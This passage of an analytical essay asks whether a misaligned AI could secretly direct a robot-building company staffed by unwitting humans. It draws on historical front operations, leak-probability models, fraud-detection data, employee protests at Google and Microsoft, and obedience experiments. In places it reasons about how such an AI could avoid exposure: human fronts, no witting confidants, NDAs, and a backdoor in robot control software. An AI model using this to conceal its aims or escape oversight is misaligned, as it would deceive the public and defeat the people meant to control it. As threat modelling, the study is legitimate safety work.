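The Greenbrier is a luxury hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia, about 250 miles from Washington. In 1959 the government began building a bunker underneath it where Congress could meet during a nuclear war. The work took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A new hotel wing hid the bunker, and part of the bunker served as an exhibition hall where car companies and doctors held meetings.

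Some of the builders suspected that the structure had a hidden purpose. Randy Wickline, a construction worker, later told the journalist Ted Gup that "a fool would have known" it was not there just to keep the rain off. The magazine Coffee or Die, which repeats his remark, adds that workers at the resort had long suspected the structure's true purpose. Wickline was speaking about three decades later, so hindsight may have made the purpose seem more obvious than it was at the time. It was also easier to recognise a bunker than to guess that it was for Congress.

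There were other clues. In KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011), the hotel's historian recalls noticing a very large number of bathrooms, most of them for men. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw*, the government enlarged the airport at Lewisburg, a nearby town of a few thousand people, so that the largest jets could land there. Workers at the Mosler Safe Company had built blast doors weighing more than 20 tons each, and a photograph on the Brookings website shows the workers beside one.

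The people who maintained the bunker posed as Forsythe Associates, the hotel's television repair company. A tour guide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that about 20% of their work really was repairing hotel televisions. Alastair Philip Wiper's *Codename Project Greek Island*, a page on a personal website, puts their number at 12 to 15. This is weak evidence, but better counts are hard to find, and there seems to be no count of the builders. The railway company that owned the hotel also knew about the bunker. Congressional leaders said in a statement that "very few in Congress or the executive branch knew" (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*).

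These local suspicions did not become national news for more than thirty years. Perhaps people in the town had little reason to pass them on, or approved of the bunker. The leak that ended the secret apparently came from senior government officials. Guests never asked for rooms in the new wing, so when Gup did in 1992, the hotel checked his background and found that he had already written about another government refuge. Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help* reports that the hotel's president wanted to talk him out of the story, but the government refused to support him. Congressional leaders met editors at the Washington Post several times and could not talk them out of it either. The Post published Gup's article on 31 May, and the government decommissioned the bunker three years later.

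### ANOM

The FBI secretly ran ANOM, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. In 2018 the FBI had shut down Phantom Secure, which was in the same business. A person who had worked with Phantom Secure became an FBI informant, served as the front for ANOM and received $170,000, according to SecurityWeek. Each ANOM phone had a digital master key that only the FBI could use, and sent a copy of every message to a server the FBI controlled.

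The informant offered the phones to distributors who had sold the informant's earlier products and trusted him or her. They sold about 50 in Australia as a trial starting in October 2018, with the Australian police working alongside the FBI. Corder, Perry and Spagat of the Associated Press date the launch to October 2019, which may refer to wider sales. By the end of the operation, the distributors had sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups. In American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, a former prosecutor explained that companies in this market routinely hack and discredit one another, so ANOM had to look credible to suspicious buyers and hostile competitors.

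Prosecutors in San Diego indicted 17 people over the distribution of the phones, and all eight extradited so far have admitted taking part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*. The distributors did not know that they were working for the FBI, but they were not innocent agents, because they knew they were selling to criminals.

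ANOM ended when the police revealed it in June 2021 and made more than 500 arrests in two days, not because of a leak. The operation had run for less than three years, about as long as the reference case, and many of the people it deceived had work that required them to be suspicious. However, that work also made them easier to deceive. A drug trafficker expects a phone supplier to hide its owners, and a distributor with doubts was unlikely to report them to the police.

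### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Workforce | People who knew | Years | Which secrets held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Over 180 before the sale, over 250 by 1975 | Probably a handful of insiders, and more people in several governments | 1970 to 2018, disclosed in 2020 | Purpose and director, although some engineers suspected both | The CIA sold it, and its internal history later leaked |
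| Glomar Explorer | No reliable count | No reliable count | At most seven, to 1975 | Purpose and director | A burglary, and the search for a stolen document |
| Greenbrier bunker | No count of builders | 12 to 15 maintenance staff by one weak account, some hotel managers and a few officials | 1959 to 1992 | Existence and purpose nationally, much less well among local workers | A leak, apparently from senior officials |
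| ANOM | Unknown, with 17 people indicted | One known informant at the company, and police in several countries | 2018 to 2021 | Purpose and director | The FBI revealed it |

The table omits the fourth secret because every director was human. Crypto is the only one of the four with a known headcount, and it had about a twentieth of the staff in the reference case, so these cases are weak evidence on whether thousands of employees could remain ignorant. They are better evidence that a company can hide its owner from most of its staff for decades, and that the staff most likely to become suspicious are those who understand the product.

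The cover stories worked partly because they were largely true. Crypto's machines did encrypt messages, Forsythe's men did repair televisions, and ANOM's phones did connect their users. The warehouse robots in the reference case would give its cover story the same advantage.

All four projects also had a state behind them, which makes them less useful as precedents for an AI. Governments covered Crypto's losses and paid the ransom for its salesman, and Swiss intelligence misled the police on a question that could have ended the operation. Colby could ask journalists to stay silent on national security grounds, and ANOM's founders were working for the police, so they did not have to fear them. But some of the concealment did not need a state's help. The Liechtenstein lawyers were a private firm, and a police investigation supported by a government minister failed to get past their shell companies.

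These cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to work out a success rate. The table omits hidden companies that nobody has discovered, which makes concealment look harder than it is. It also omits fronts that collapsed within a few weeks, because few people wrote about them, and this makes concealment look easier. There is no good way to tell which group is larger, but some hidden companies have certainly gone undiscovered. Former intelligence officials told Miller that after the Germans left, the CIA used money from Crypto to secretly buy a second encryption company and support a third. The documents he read give no details of either company.

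## How does the chance of a leak grow with people and time?

A common objection to claims that a large secret exists is that someone would have talked. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross 2022) calls this the argument from loose lips. Its best-known numerical version is the model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016), which was built to test popular claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. The model is an obvious choice for the reference case, but it needs some corrections first.

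### Grimes's model

Grimes supposes that each person in a conspiracy has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any one year, whether deliberately or by accident. He assumes that a single leak is enough to expose the secret, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders. If N people keep the secret for t years, the chance of exposure, L, is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The first part is the standard Poisson formula for rare events. It gives the chance of at least one event in t years if φ events happen per year on average.

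To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme, in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory was using unsound methods. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to the leak rate.

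| Case | People assumed | Years | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in ten thousand |

He then applied the lowest rate to the conspiracy theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a hoax, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in 3.68 years. To keep the chance below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could have no more than 1,257 members.

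The headcounts are poor estimates of how many people knew. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff, and the other two are modern staff numbers for the Public Health Service and the FBI laboratory. Grimes admits that far fewer people probably knew. He deliberately chose high numbers because a larger N gives a lower p, which favours the conspirators. Robbins (2017) replies in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that PRISM might have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens, and that three guesses cannot support a general rate.

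The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. To allow for secrets whose keepers gradually die, Grimes put the falling number of people into a formula that only works for a constant number. His curves therefore showed the chance that a secret had already come out rising for some years and then falling. A reader posting as nmrqip on the journal's website compared this to dead patients coming back to life, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. He said, correctly, that his conclusions still held because they had assumed a constant number of people. Deaths matter little over ten years. With conspirators aged 40 on average, the corrected limit for keeping the chance of a leak below 5% is about 1,328 people instead of 1,257.

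### Very large groups

The correction left another problem in place. The Poisson formula needs the average number of leaks per year, N × p, but Ross's step-by-step derivation shows that Grimes uses the chance of at least one leak in a year. The two are almost equal for small groups. However, a chance cannot exceed 1, so Grimes's formula caps the average at one leak a year, no matter how many people know.

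If everyone on Earth knew a secret, Grimes's formula would still give it a 37% chance of lasting a year, and the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95%. Because the formula limits how much adding people can shorten that time, his results for the largest conspiracies are close together. He gets 3.68 years for NASA's 411,000 employees and 3.17 years for 714,000 employees of drug companies.

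A simpler formula avoids the ceiling. One person keeps quiet for one year with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, N people all keep quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N × t), so:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

With this formula, NASA's secret would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 1.8 years and the drug companies' in about one.

### The reference case

The table below compares the two formulas at Grimes's lowest and highest rates, rounded. The first row is the reference case. The second extends it to the roughly seven years the company would need to make a million robots.

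| Group and period | Simple formula, 4 in a million | Grimes, 4 in a million | Simple formula, 2.5 in ten thousand | Grimes, 2.5 in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people, 2 years | 4% | 4% | 92% | 76% |
| 5,000 people, 7 years | 13% | 13% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 million people, 1 year | 98% | 63% | Almost 100% | 63% |

The gap between 4% and 92% comes entirely from p, which is about sixty times higher in the FBI case than in the other two. Over two years, 5,000 people would produce an average of 0.04 leaks at the low rate and 2.5 at the high rate. The three cases therefore support opposite conclusions about whether 5,000 people could keep a secret for two years, and the model can't help decide between them. It is more useful for showing how risk accumulates, since doubling the people has the same effect as doubling the years. Staff turnover would add to the number of people,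 as it did at Oak Ridge.

### Counting the people who know

Much of the sixtyfold difference may reflect how Grimes counted people rather than how discreet those people were. He counted the staff of a whole agency for PRISM and for Tuskegee, but only the staff of a single laboratory for the FBI. Only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the FBI scandal. If he had counted only them, the FBI rate would have been about 0.4% a year, or a thousand times the PRISM rate.

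Hagen makes this objection at length in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He quotes the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who points out that some members of a conspiracy may not know they are in one. Hagen suggests that a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who could have revealed it. At Grimes's lowest rate, a group of 300 would take about 2,400 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

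However, that calculation corrects the headcount for the moon hoax but not for PRISM, which was used to estimate the leak rate. People have to be counted the same way in both cases. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the estimated leak rate per person would have been a hundred times higher, and a moon hoax involving 300 people would have reached a 95% chance of leaking in about 24 years.

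Grimes's rates are per employee of an institution that is hiding something, and most of those employees may know nothing about it. Applying the rates to all 5,000 workers at the robot company is fair only if a similar proportion of them know the company's purpose. In the reference case, only a few people who front for the AI might know, so the proportion is probably much lower.

### Two rates instead of one

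Only a witting person can reveal what the company is for. An unwitting worker can still tell someone that the company exists and that something about it seems odd, which might prompt an outsider to investigate. These are different events, so they need separate rates:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(W × t) × (1 − r × c)^(U × t)

Here W is the number of witting people, and q is the chance per year that each one reveals the purpose to someone who can act on it. U is the number of unwitting workers, and r is the chance per year that each one reports something odd to such a person. The chance that a report leads someone to discover the purpose or the director is c.

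Suppose q is 0.4%, the rate for the 28 FBI analysts. Suppose also that one unwitting worker in a thousand makes a report each year and that one report in a hundred leads to discovery. The last two numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them. Over two years, 5,000 unwitting workers would make about ten reports.

| Witting people | Chance that one reveals the purpose | Chance that a report of something odd exposes it | Chance of either |
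|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 55% | 10% | 59% |

When no human knows what the work is really for, the first kind of leak can't happen, no matter how many people work for the company or for how long. No human conspiracy has been in this position, because at least the person in charge knew its purpose. A misaligned AI that needed no human confidants would therefore remove the most common risk in stories of betrayed secrets, such as Klaus Fuchs passing the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

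The size of the workforce would still matter. With 50,000 unwitting workers instead of 5,000, the chance of exposure through odd reports would rise from 10% to 63%. It would rise just as much with 5,000 workers if outsiders followed up reports ten times as effectively. So the secrecy of a company with no witting humans depends on how unremarkable its behaviour is and how inattentive the authorities are.

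The number of people who know the secret might also rise above zero. According to Dentith, none of Grimes's three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Whitehurst exposed misconduct he had taken no part in, and Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. The former head of research who went to the Swiss police about Crypto AG had also found out what the company was hiding. A worker who finds out is probably more likely to talk than someone who agreed to the plan at the start, since he has less guilt to hide. For such people, even 0.4% a year may be much too low.

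### Leaks that come together, and leaks that fail

Both the simple formula and the version with two rates assume that people act independently. Colleagues don't, because they share a canteen, hear the same rumours and react to the same accident or round of dismissals, so leaks tend to cluster. For a given average rate, clustering means more companies have no leak, while others have several.

Suppose that half of companies like the one in the reference case have discreet staff who leak at Grimes's low rate, and half have talkative staff who leak at his high rate. A leak would occur at 4% of the discreet companies and 92% of the talkative ones, or 48% overall. Putting the average of the two rates into the simple formula gives 72%, so ignoring what colleagues have in common overstates the chance of a leak.

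Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough has the same effect. Hagen lists several disclosures of NSA surveillance before Snowden's that changed little. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial condemning the study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, and nothing happened.

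If it took two leaks to convince anyone, the reference case's chance of exposure would fall from 92% to 71% at the high rate, and from 4% to less than 0.1% at the low rate. Clustering would then work partly against the company, because a worker who hears that a colleague has spoken out may be more willing to confirm the story. But an unwitting worker would struggle to provide proof, because he doesn't know which facts matter.

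Grimes's three cases, like the four company cases, leave out secrets that nobody has discovered. He concedes that this could make his leak rates too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, objects that nobody can know how many secrets remain undiscovered. Ross adds that the argument from loose lips doesn't rule out small conspiracies that don't need to recruit anyone else. A project with 5,000 workers and three people who know the secret is a small conspiracy in this sense.

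### Who reveals corporate fraud

Business fraud offers many more cases than Grimes had, and is probably a closer match to the reference case because many employees of a fraudulent company know nothing about the fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main stock market regulator, in 7%.

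Most of these frauds did not come out because an employee talked. For example, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with starting the exposure of fraud at the energy company Enron, although Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower there. A model that counts only leaks from inside would miss cases like this.

Their results also suggest that leak rates depend heavily on incentives. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute this difference to an American law that gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The law matters more in healthcare because the government pays for much of it. The successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their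 jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. A worker at the robot company would face similar risks, and could hope for this reward only if the company was also cheating the government.

### How much fraud nobody finds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate how much fraud stays hidden, which studies of exposed cases leave out. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched those clients for similar fraud.

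Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds that had begun before this scrutiny were discovered at former Andersen clients and at other companies. They assumed the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud. If, for example, old frauds were discovered at three in every hundred former Andersen clients but only one in every hundred other companies, then normal scrutiny was catching at most a third of the frauds. Their best estimate is also a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

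This is better evidence than Grimes's on how often companies keep secrets, because it partly accounts for undiscovered ones. It suggests that at least half of frauds, and probably two-thirds or more, stay hidden in normal times, even at companies with outside auditors and public shareholders. At the Andersen clients, the main change was that other people looked harder, which means a higher c in the version with two rates.

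### Tips and duration

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people stealing from or cheating their own employers, which the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so tips from employees uncovered about a quarter of all the cases.

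The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. The median was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for frauds by owners and executives. The figure for owners and executives is the closer comparison for a company whose deception starts at the top, and it is one month short of the two years in the reference case. These figures cover only detected frauds. If most frauds escape detection, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for large public companies, the typical fraud may end for some other reason.

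The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. Confessions revealed only 1% or 2% of the frauds, so other people usually noticed first. If frauds came out mainly because perpetrators talked, those involving three people should last about a third as long as those involving one. Larger groups may also be better at getting round internal checks, which would offset the extra risk of a leak.

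The employers in these cases were the victims and wanted to find the fraud. Internal audits uncovered 15% of the cases and management reviews another 13%, but at the robot company the misaligned AI would control both. ACFE also found that whistleblowers who didn't use a formal reporting channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). At the robot company, an honest supervisor would probably pass the report up to the people fronting for the AI, who could reassure the worker, move him to another job or pay him to leave.

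## When do employees work out the purpose of their work, and what do they do then?

The formula with two leak rates used a guess that one unwitting worker in a thousand reports something odd each year. To make such a report, a worker first has to notice that the stated purpose does not fit what he sees. He may then try to infer the real purpose, and he has to decide whether to act. People can stop at any of these steps. Two of Crypto AG's engineers, for example, grew suspicious but stayed for years.

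Some of the best-documented recent cases come from Google and Microsoft, where employees objected to military and censorship projects. Neither company had a hidden owner, but both employ many skilled people who talk to each other. If staff often work out secrets for themselves, some should have done so at these companies.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to build AI that would help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. To teach the AI to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart, people first had to label example images. The American news site The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower (later called Figure Eight), a company that pays people to do very short tasks online.

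Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the labellers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker said the platform usually explained the reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product so that machines could recognise it, but not which company wanted the data. Figure Eight also ran similar labelling tasks for driverless cars, so even an attentive worker would have struggled to recognise the military job.

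In September 2018, six months after Google's role became public, Pleskow said he was unaware of any discontent among these workers. This is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because they lived in countries as far apart as Venezuela and Indonesia, had little contact with the company, and may never have learned that they had taken part.

Google's own employees reacted differently. The technology site Gizmodo revealed the project on 6 March 2018 and quoted anonymous employees who were already worried about it, according to Fortune (2018). In April more than 3,100 employees, about 3.5% of the workforce, signed a petition against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract (TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones*). Several employees resigned. Google had expected the contract to grow to $250 million, so the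 protest probably cost it a lot of money.

The two groups worked on the same project, and the one that knew its purpose protested. But they also differed in bargaining power. Gizmodo points out that the protesters were mostly well-paid technology workers, while the labellers would have had little influence over Google even if they had known the purpose. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in their responses was due to knowledge alone.

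### Dragonfly

Google guarded Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, much more closely. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that executives often discussed it only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. The Intercept later estimated (2019) that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees, around 0.35%, knew about it. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, discouraged the project's teams from talking to each other except through his staff, even about technical problems. Managers warned some members that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the project with other colleagues.

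These people knew the purpose of their work, so they did not have to infer it. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, warned at an early meeting in 2017 that Chinese users could face interrogation or detention for their searches. When he listed what his privacy review would examine, Beaumont replied, by Zunger's account, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Executives later discussed the project with Google's chief executive at a meeting that nobody told Zunger about. He left for another job that year, and said he would probably have resigned in protest without the offer.

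Beaumont also told staff that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin supported a return to China, but they were not allowed to discuss it with Brin. Two of The Intercept's sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position, and Brin later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly. People fronting for a misaligned AI could make similar claims about an absent owner, and most employees would have no way to check.

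The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018, after more than 18 months. If 300 people had known about it throughout, one leak would mean a rate of about 0.2% per person per year, half the rate assumed earlier for people who know a secret. The true rate may have been higher, since some of the 300 joined later and more than one may have talked. This is only one case, but it suggests that the earlier figure was of the right order of magnitude for skilled employees who dislike their work.

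The Intercept (2018) reported that managers responded by trying to cut off access to documents about the project. Members of the privacy team then complained that a data analysis system used for Dragonfly had been kept secret from them. Google shut the system down, which effectively ended the work, according to two of The Intercept's sources (2018).

Some employees who had never worked on Dragonfly did not trust this outcome and began monitoring Google's internal systems. The Intercept (2019) reports that they found about 500 changes to the code of two related phone apps in December 2018, and more than 400 over the next two months. About 100 people were still assigned to the project's budget. The group concluded that development was continuing, but other people who knew the project thought the engineers might be finishing their old tasks.

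The code had been changing at a similar pace since August 2017, a year before the story broke. There is no sign that anyone outside the project noticed the pattern during that year, although it isn't clear how many outsiders could have seen the code. People searched effectively once they had heard of Dragonfly and knew what to look for.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In late 2021 the head of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit use Azure, the company's cloud computing service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian published in August 2025, reported that the unit had used Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents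 and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". They knew that Unit 8200 had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Some Microsoft staff on the project had served in the unit, which would have made it easier to guess. Microsoft denied knowing of any surveillance of civilians, and the claim that its executives could guess comes from one anonymous person who worked for the customer.

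Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer in Microsoft's AI division, had far less evidence of how her work was being used. Middle East Eye's *Inside the campaign to end Microsoft's collaboration with the Israeli army* reports that she had been there three years when she read in early 2025 that the company was supplying AI to the Israeli military. Her work included transcription, and she had thought it useful for translation and for people with disabilities. In an email published in The Siasat Daily's *After protest, Microsoft engineer slams company's ties with Israel*, she wrote that nobody had told her Microsoft would sell her work to the military. She could hardly have learned this from the software, because a program that transcribes speech does the same thing for every customer.

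Aboussad interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event in April 2025, and the company fired her and another protester (Fortune, 2025). In May it was blocking staff emails that mentioned Palestine, according to The Intercept (2025). In August it fired four more employees after protests on its premises, including two who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith (The Times of Israel, *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*). By then more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against the contracts, according to Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025).

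Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services on 25 September, seven weeks after the investigation appeared and nearly four years after the meeting with Nadella. The protests had kept attention on the subject, but an earlier company review had found no evidence of harm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff that the Guardian's reporting relied partly on people outside Microsoft, who had information the company could not access because it does not look at its customers' data. In this case, the supplier needed someone on the customer's side to reveal what the customer was doing.

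In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office left after an investigation into claims that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems (Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*). The investigation also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military, according to Guardian reporting cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). If the claims are right, the local office understood the work better than headquarters did and kept quiet, perhaps out of loyalty to the customer. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries and describes a new channel for reporting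 concerns anonymously.

Others kept protesting based on what was already public. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported in July that a technician in Italy had resigned over Microsoft's support for Unit 8200 and urged his colleagues to act. In August, organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

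### What helps and what gets in the way

The table sets out how conditions at work are likely to affect each step. The entries are judgments based on these cases, not measurements.

| Condition | Noticing a poor fit | Inferring the purpose | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad view of the project | Helps | Helps a great deal | Helps, by providing evidence |
| Technical skill | Helps if the product itself looks wrong | Helps | Helps, since skilled people find new jobs more easily |
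| Contact with colleagues | Helps | Helps, since people can combine what they know | Helps or hinders, depending on how colleagues react |
| Good pay | Little effect | May discourage questions | Hinders, unless the worker can afford to leave |
| Fear of dismissal | Little effect | Discourages questions | Hinders |
| Confidentiality contract | Little effect | Hinders, by keeping colleagues from comparing notes | Hinders |

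A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal the employer's information. Dragonfly's confidentiality rules stopped its members from talking to other Google employees as well as outsiders. Such rules matter most when each person knows only a small part of the truth. The robot company could use an ordinary nondisclosure agreement without attracting suspicion, since many firms want to protect their designs.

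Colleagues can discourage a worker as well as help him. The Psychologist, discussing research by Marcia Miceli and others on employees who see wrongdoing, suggests that organisations should teach staff what counts as enough evidence, keep co-workers from dismissing their concerns, and help staff feel that speaking up could change something. A worker at the robot company would probably have none of this support. He might notice an unexplained component or an odd delivery, but his colleagues could easily think of an innocent reason for it.

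Skill has mixed effects, because people who can easily find another job can also leave without telling anyone outside the company. The Intercept knew of six employees who left Google between December 2018 and March 2019 at least partly over Dragonfly, which was public by then. If they had resigned quietly a year earlier, Google would have had fewer critics on its staff and the project would have been just as secret.

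### An experiment on obeying, refusing and reporting

All these cases became news because somebody objected, so they are weak evidence of how many people would have gone along. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, tested this in a laboratory at VU University in Amsterdam. Their participants were 149 students, who received €7 or course credit.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six panicked and some hallucinated. Two asked to stop, but the researchers refused because stopping would have spoiled the data. The experimenter wanted to repeat the experiment on students, and he asked each participant to write a message persuading the friends they had named to take part.

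The experimenter left the participant alone for three minutes to think, then led the way to a second room with a computer. He explained that the message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He then left for seven minutes. The room also contained a mailbox and forms from a university research committee, so anyone who thought the study unethical could report it anonymously.

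Neither the Rome experiment nor the planned repeat was real. Bocchiaro and colleagues wanted to know who would write the message, who would refuse, and who would report the experimenter. They also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what an average student at the university would do.

| Response | What participants did | What other students predicted for themselves | What they predicted for an average student |
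|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had first written the message. Counting them, 83% of all participants did what he had asked. Those who obeyed often said they had simply done the task they were given. Personality tests did not distinguish them from the others, although Bocchiaro and colleagues note that the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

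Because people's predictions differ from their behaviour, there is reason to doubt anyone who is sure he would speak up, including a worker at the robot company. But the size of the gap depends on the situation. In an earlier experiment, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, asked people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30% followed the orders to the end, possibly because the victim was in the same session, whereas the students in Amsterdam were writing to friends elsewhere. People assembling robots would be even further from anyone they might harm.

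### From the laboratory to a paid job

The 9.4% from the Amsterdam session is not a usable forecast for a workplace, because the students' situation differed from an employee's in ways that could raise or lower the figure, and it is hard to say which matter more. The students had almost nothing to lose by refusing, since they could leave without a penalty and the form was anonymous. An employee who refuses may lose his income, which suggests that the laboratory overstates how many people would report their employer. On the other hand, the session lasted about 40 minutes, and the students had only ten minutes to think and nobody to consult. In a job that lasts for years, an employee can think for months, collect documents and find colleagues who agree with him. Zunger and some of the other Dragonfly staff went along with the project, or complained only internally, for a long time before they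 spoke to the press.

An employer that only needs the work done can be content if 80% of its staff comply, but one that also needs secrecy has to worry about the few who report it. If ten workers learned what the robots were for, and each independently had a 9.4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. With twenty workers, it would be 86%. Even if each worker's chance were only a tenth as high, the chance of at least one report from twenty workers would be about 17%.

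The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people see through a cover story, because the participants were given one. Bocchiaro and colleagues started with 160 students and dropped 11 (7%) who had become suspicious about the nature of the study. The other 149 believed the cover story completely. Students may be more alert than most employees, since they often know that psychologists deceive people in experiments, but they had less than an hour to become suspicious, and employees would have longer. At the same 7% rate, 350 people in a workforce of 5,000 would become suspicious.

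### What an unwitting worker could do with a suspicion

A hidden employer might struggle to keep its purpose secret. Skilled staff sometimes infer what they have not been told, as some of Microsoft's executives in Israel may have done, and a few people will risk their jobs to tell others. Google could not keep Dragonfly secret for two years despite its precautions.

However, most of the people who acted in these cases knew the purpose because they had been told or had read about it. Dragonfly's staff heard it from their managers, and Aboussad read about it in the news. The Maven labellers were unaware of the purpose and are not known to have acted. It is hard to refuse work on the basis of a purpose you don't know. None of these cases includes a large group of employees who worked out a hidden purpose from their own tasks and then exposed it.

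The second reading seems to fit the reference case better, mainly because most of the parts the workers made would be the same with or without a back door, just as the same labelled pictures can serve a drone or a driverless car. Only people who understood the control software could find the back door. If the AI wrote that software itself, the staff might include no such people, or only a few testers. Like Crypto AG's engineers, those testers would be the most likely to suspect the truth.

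If an outsider published an accusation first, the other workers would become more dangerous to the company because they would know what to search for, as Google's employees did with Dragonfly. Some of them would have direct access to the robots, tools and design files.

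## Can strangers be hired online for tasks they do not understand?

The people who labelled drone images for Project Maven never met their customer or learned its name. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian intelligence services have kept a similar distance from the people who carry out their sabotage in Europe. They recruit strangers, often through messaging apps such as Telegram, to spray graffiti, photograph sites, carry parcels and set fires. This is probably the best-documented recent case of people doing physical work for an organiser they have never met.

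### Who the recruits are

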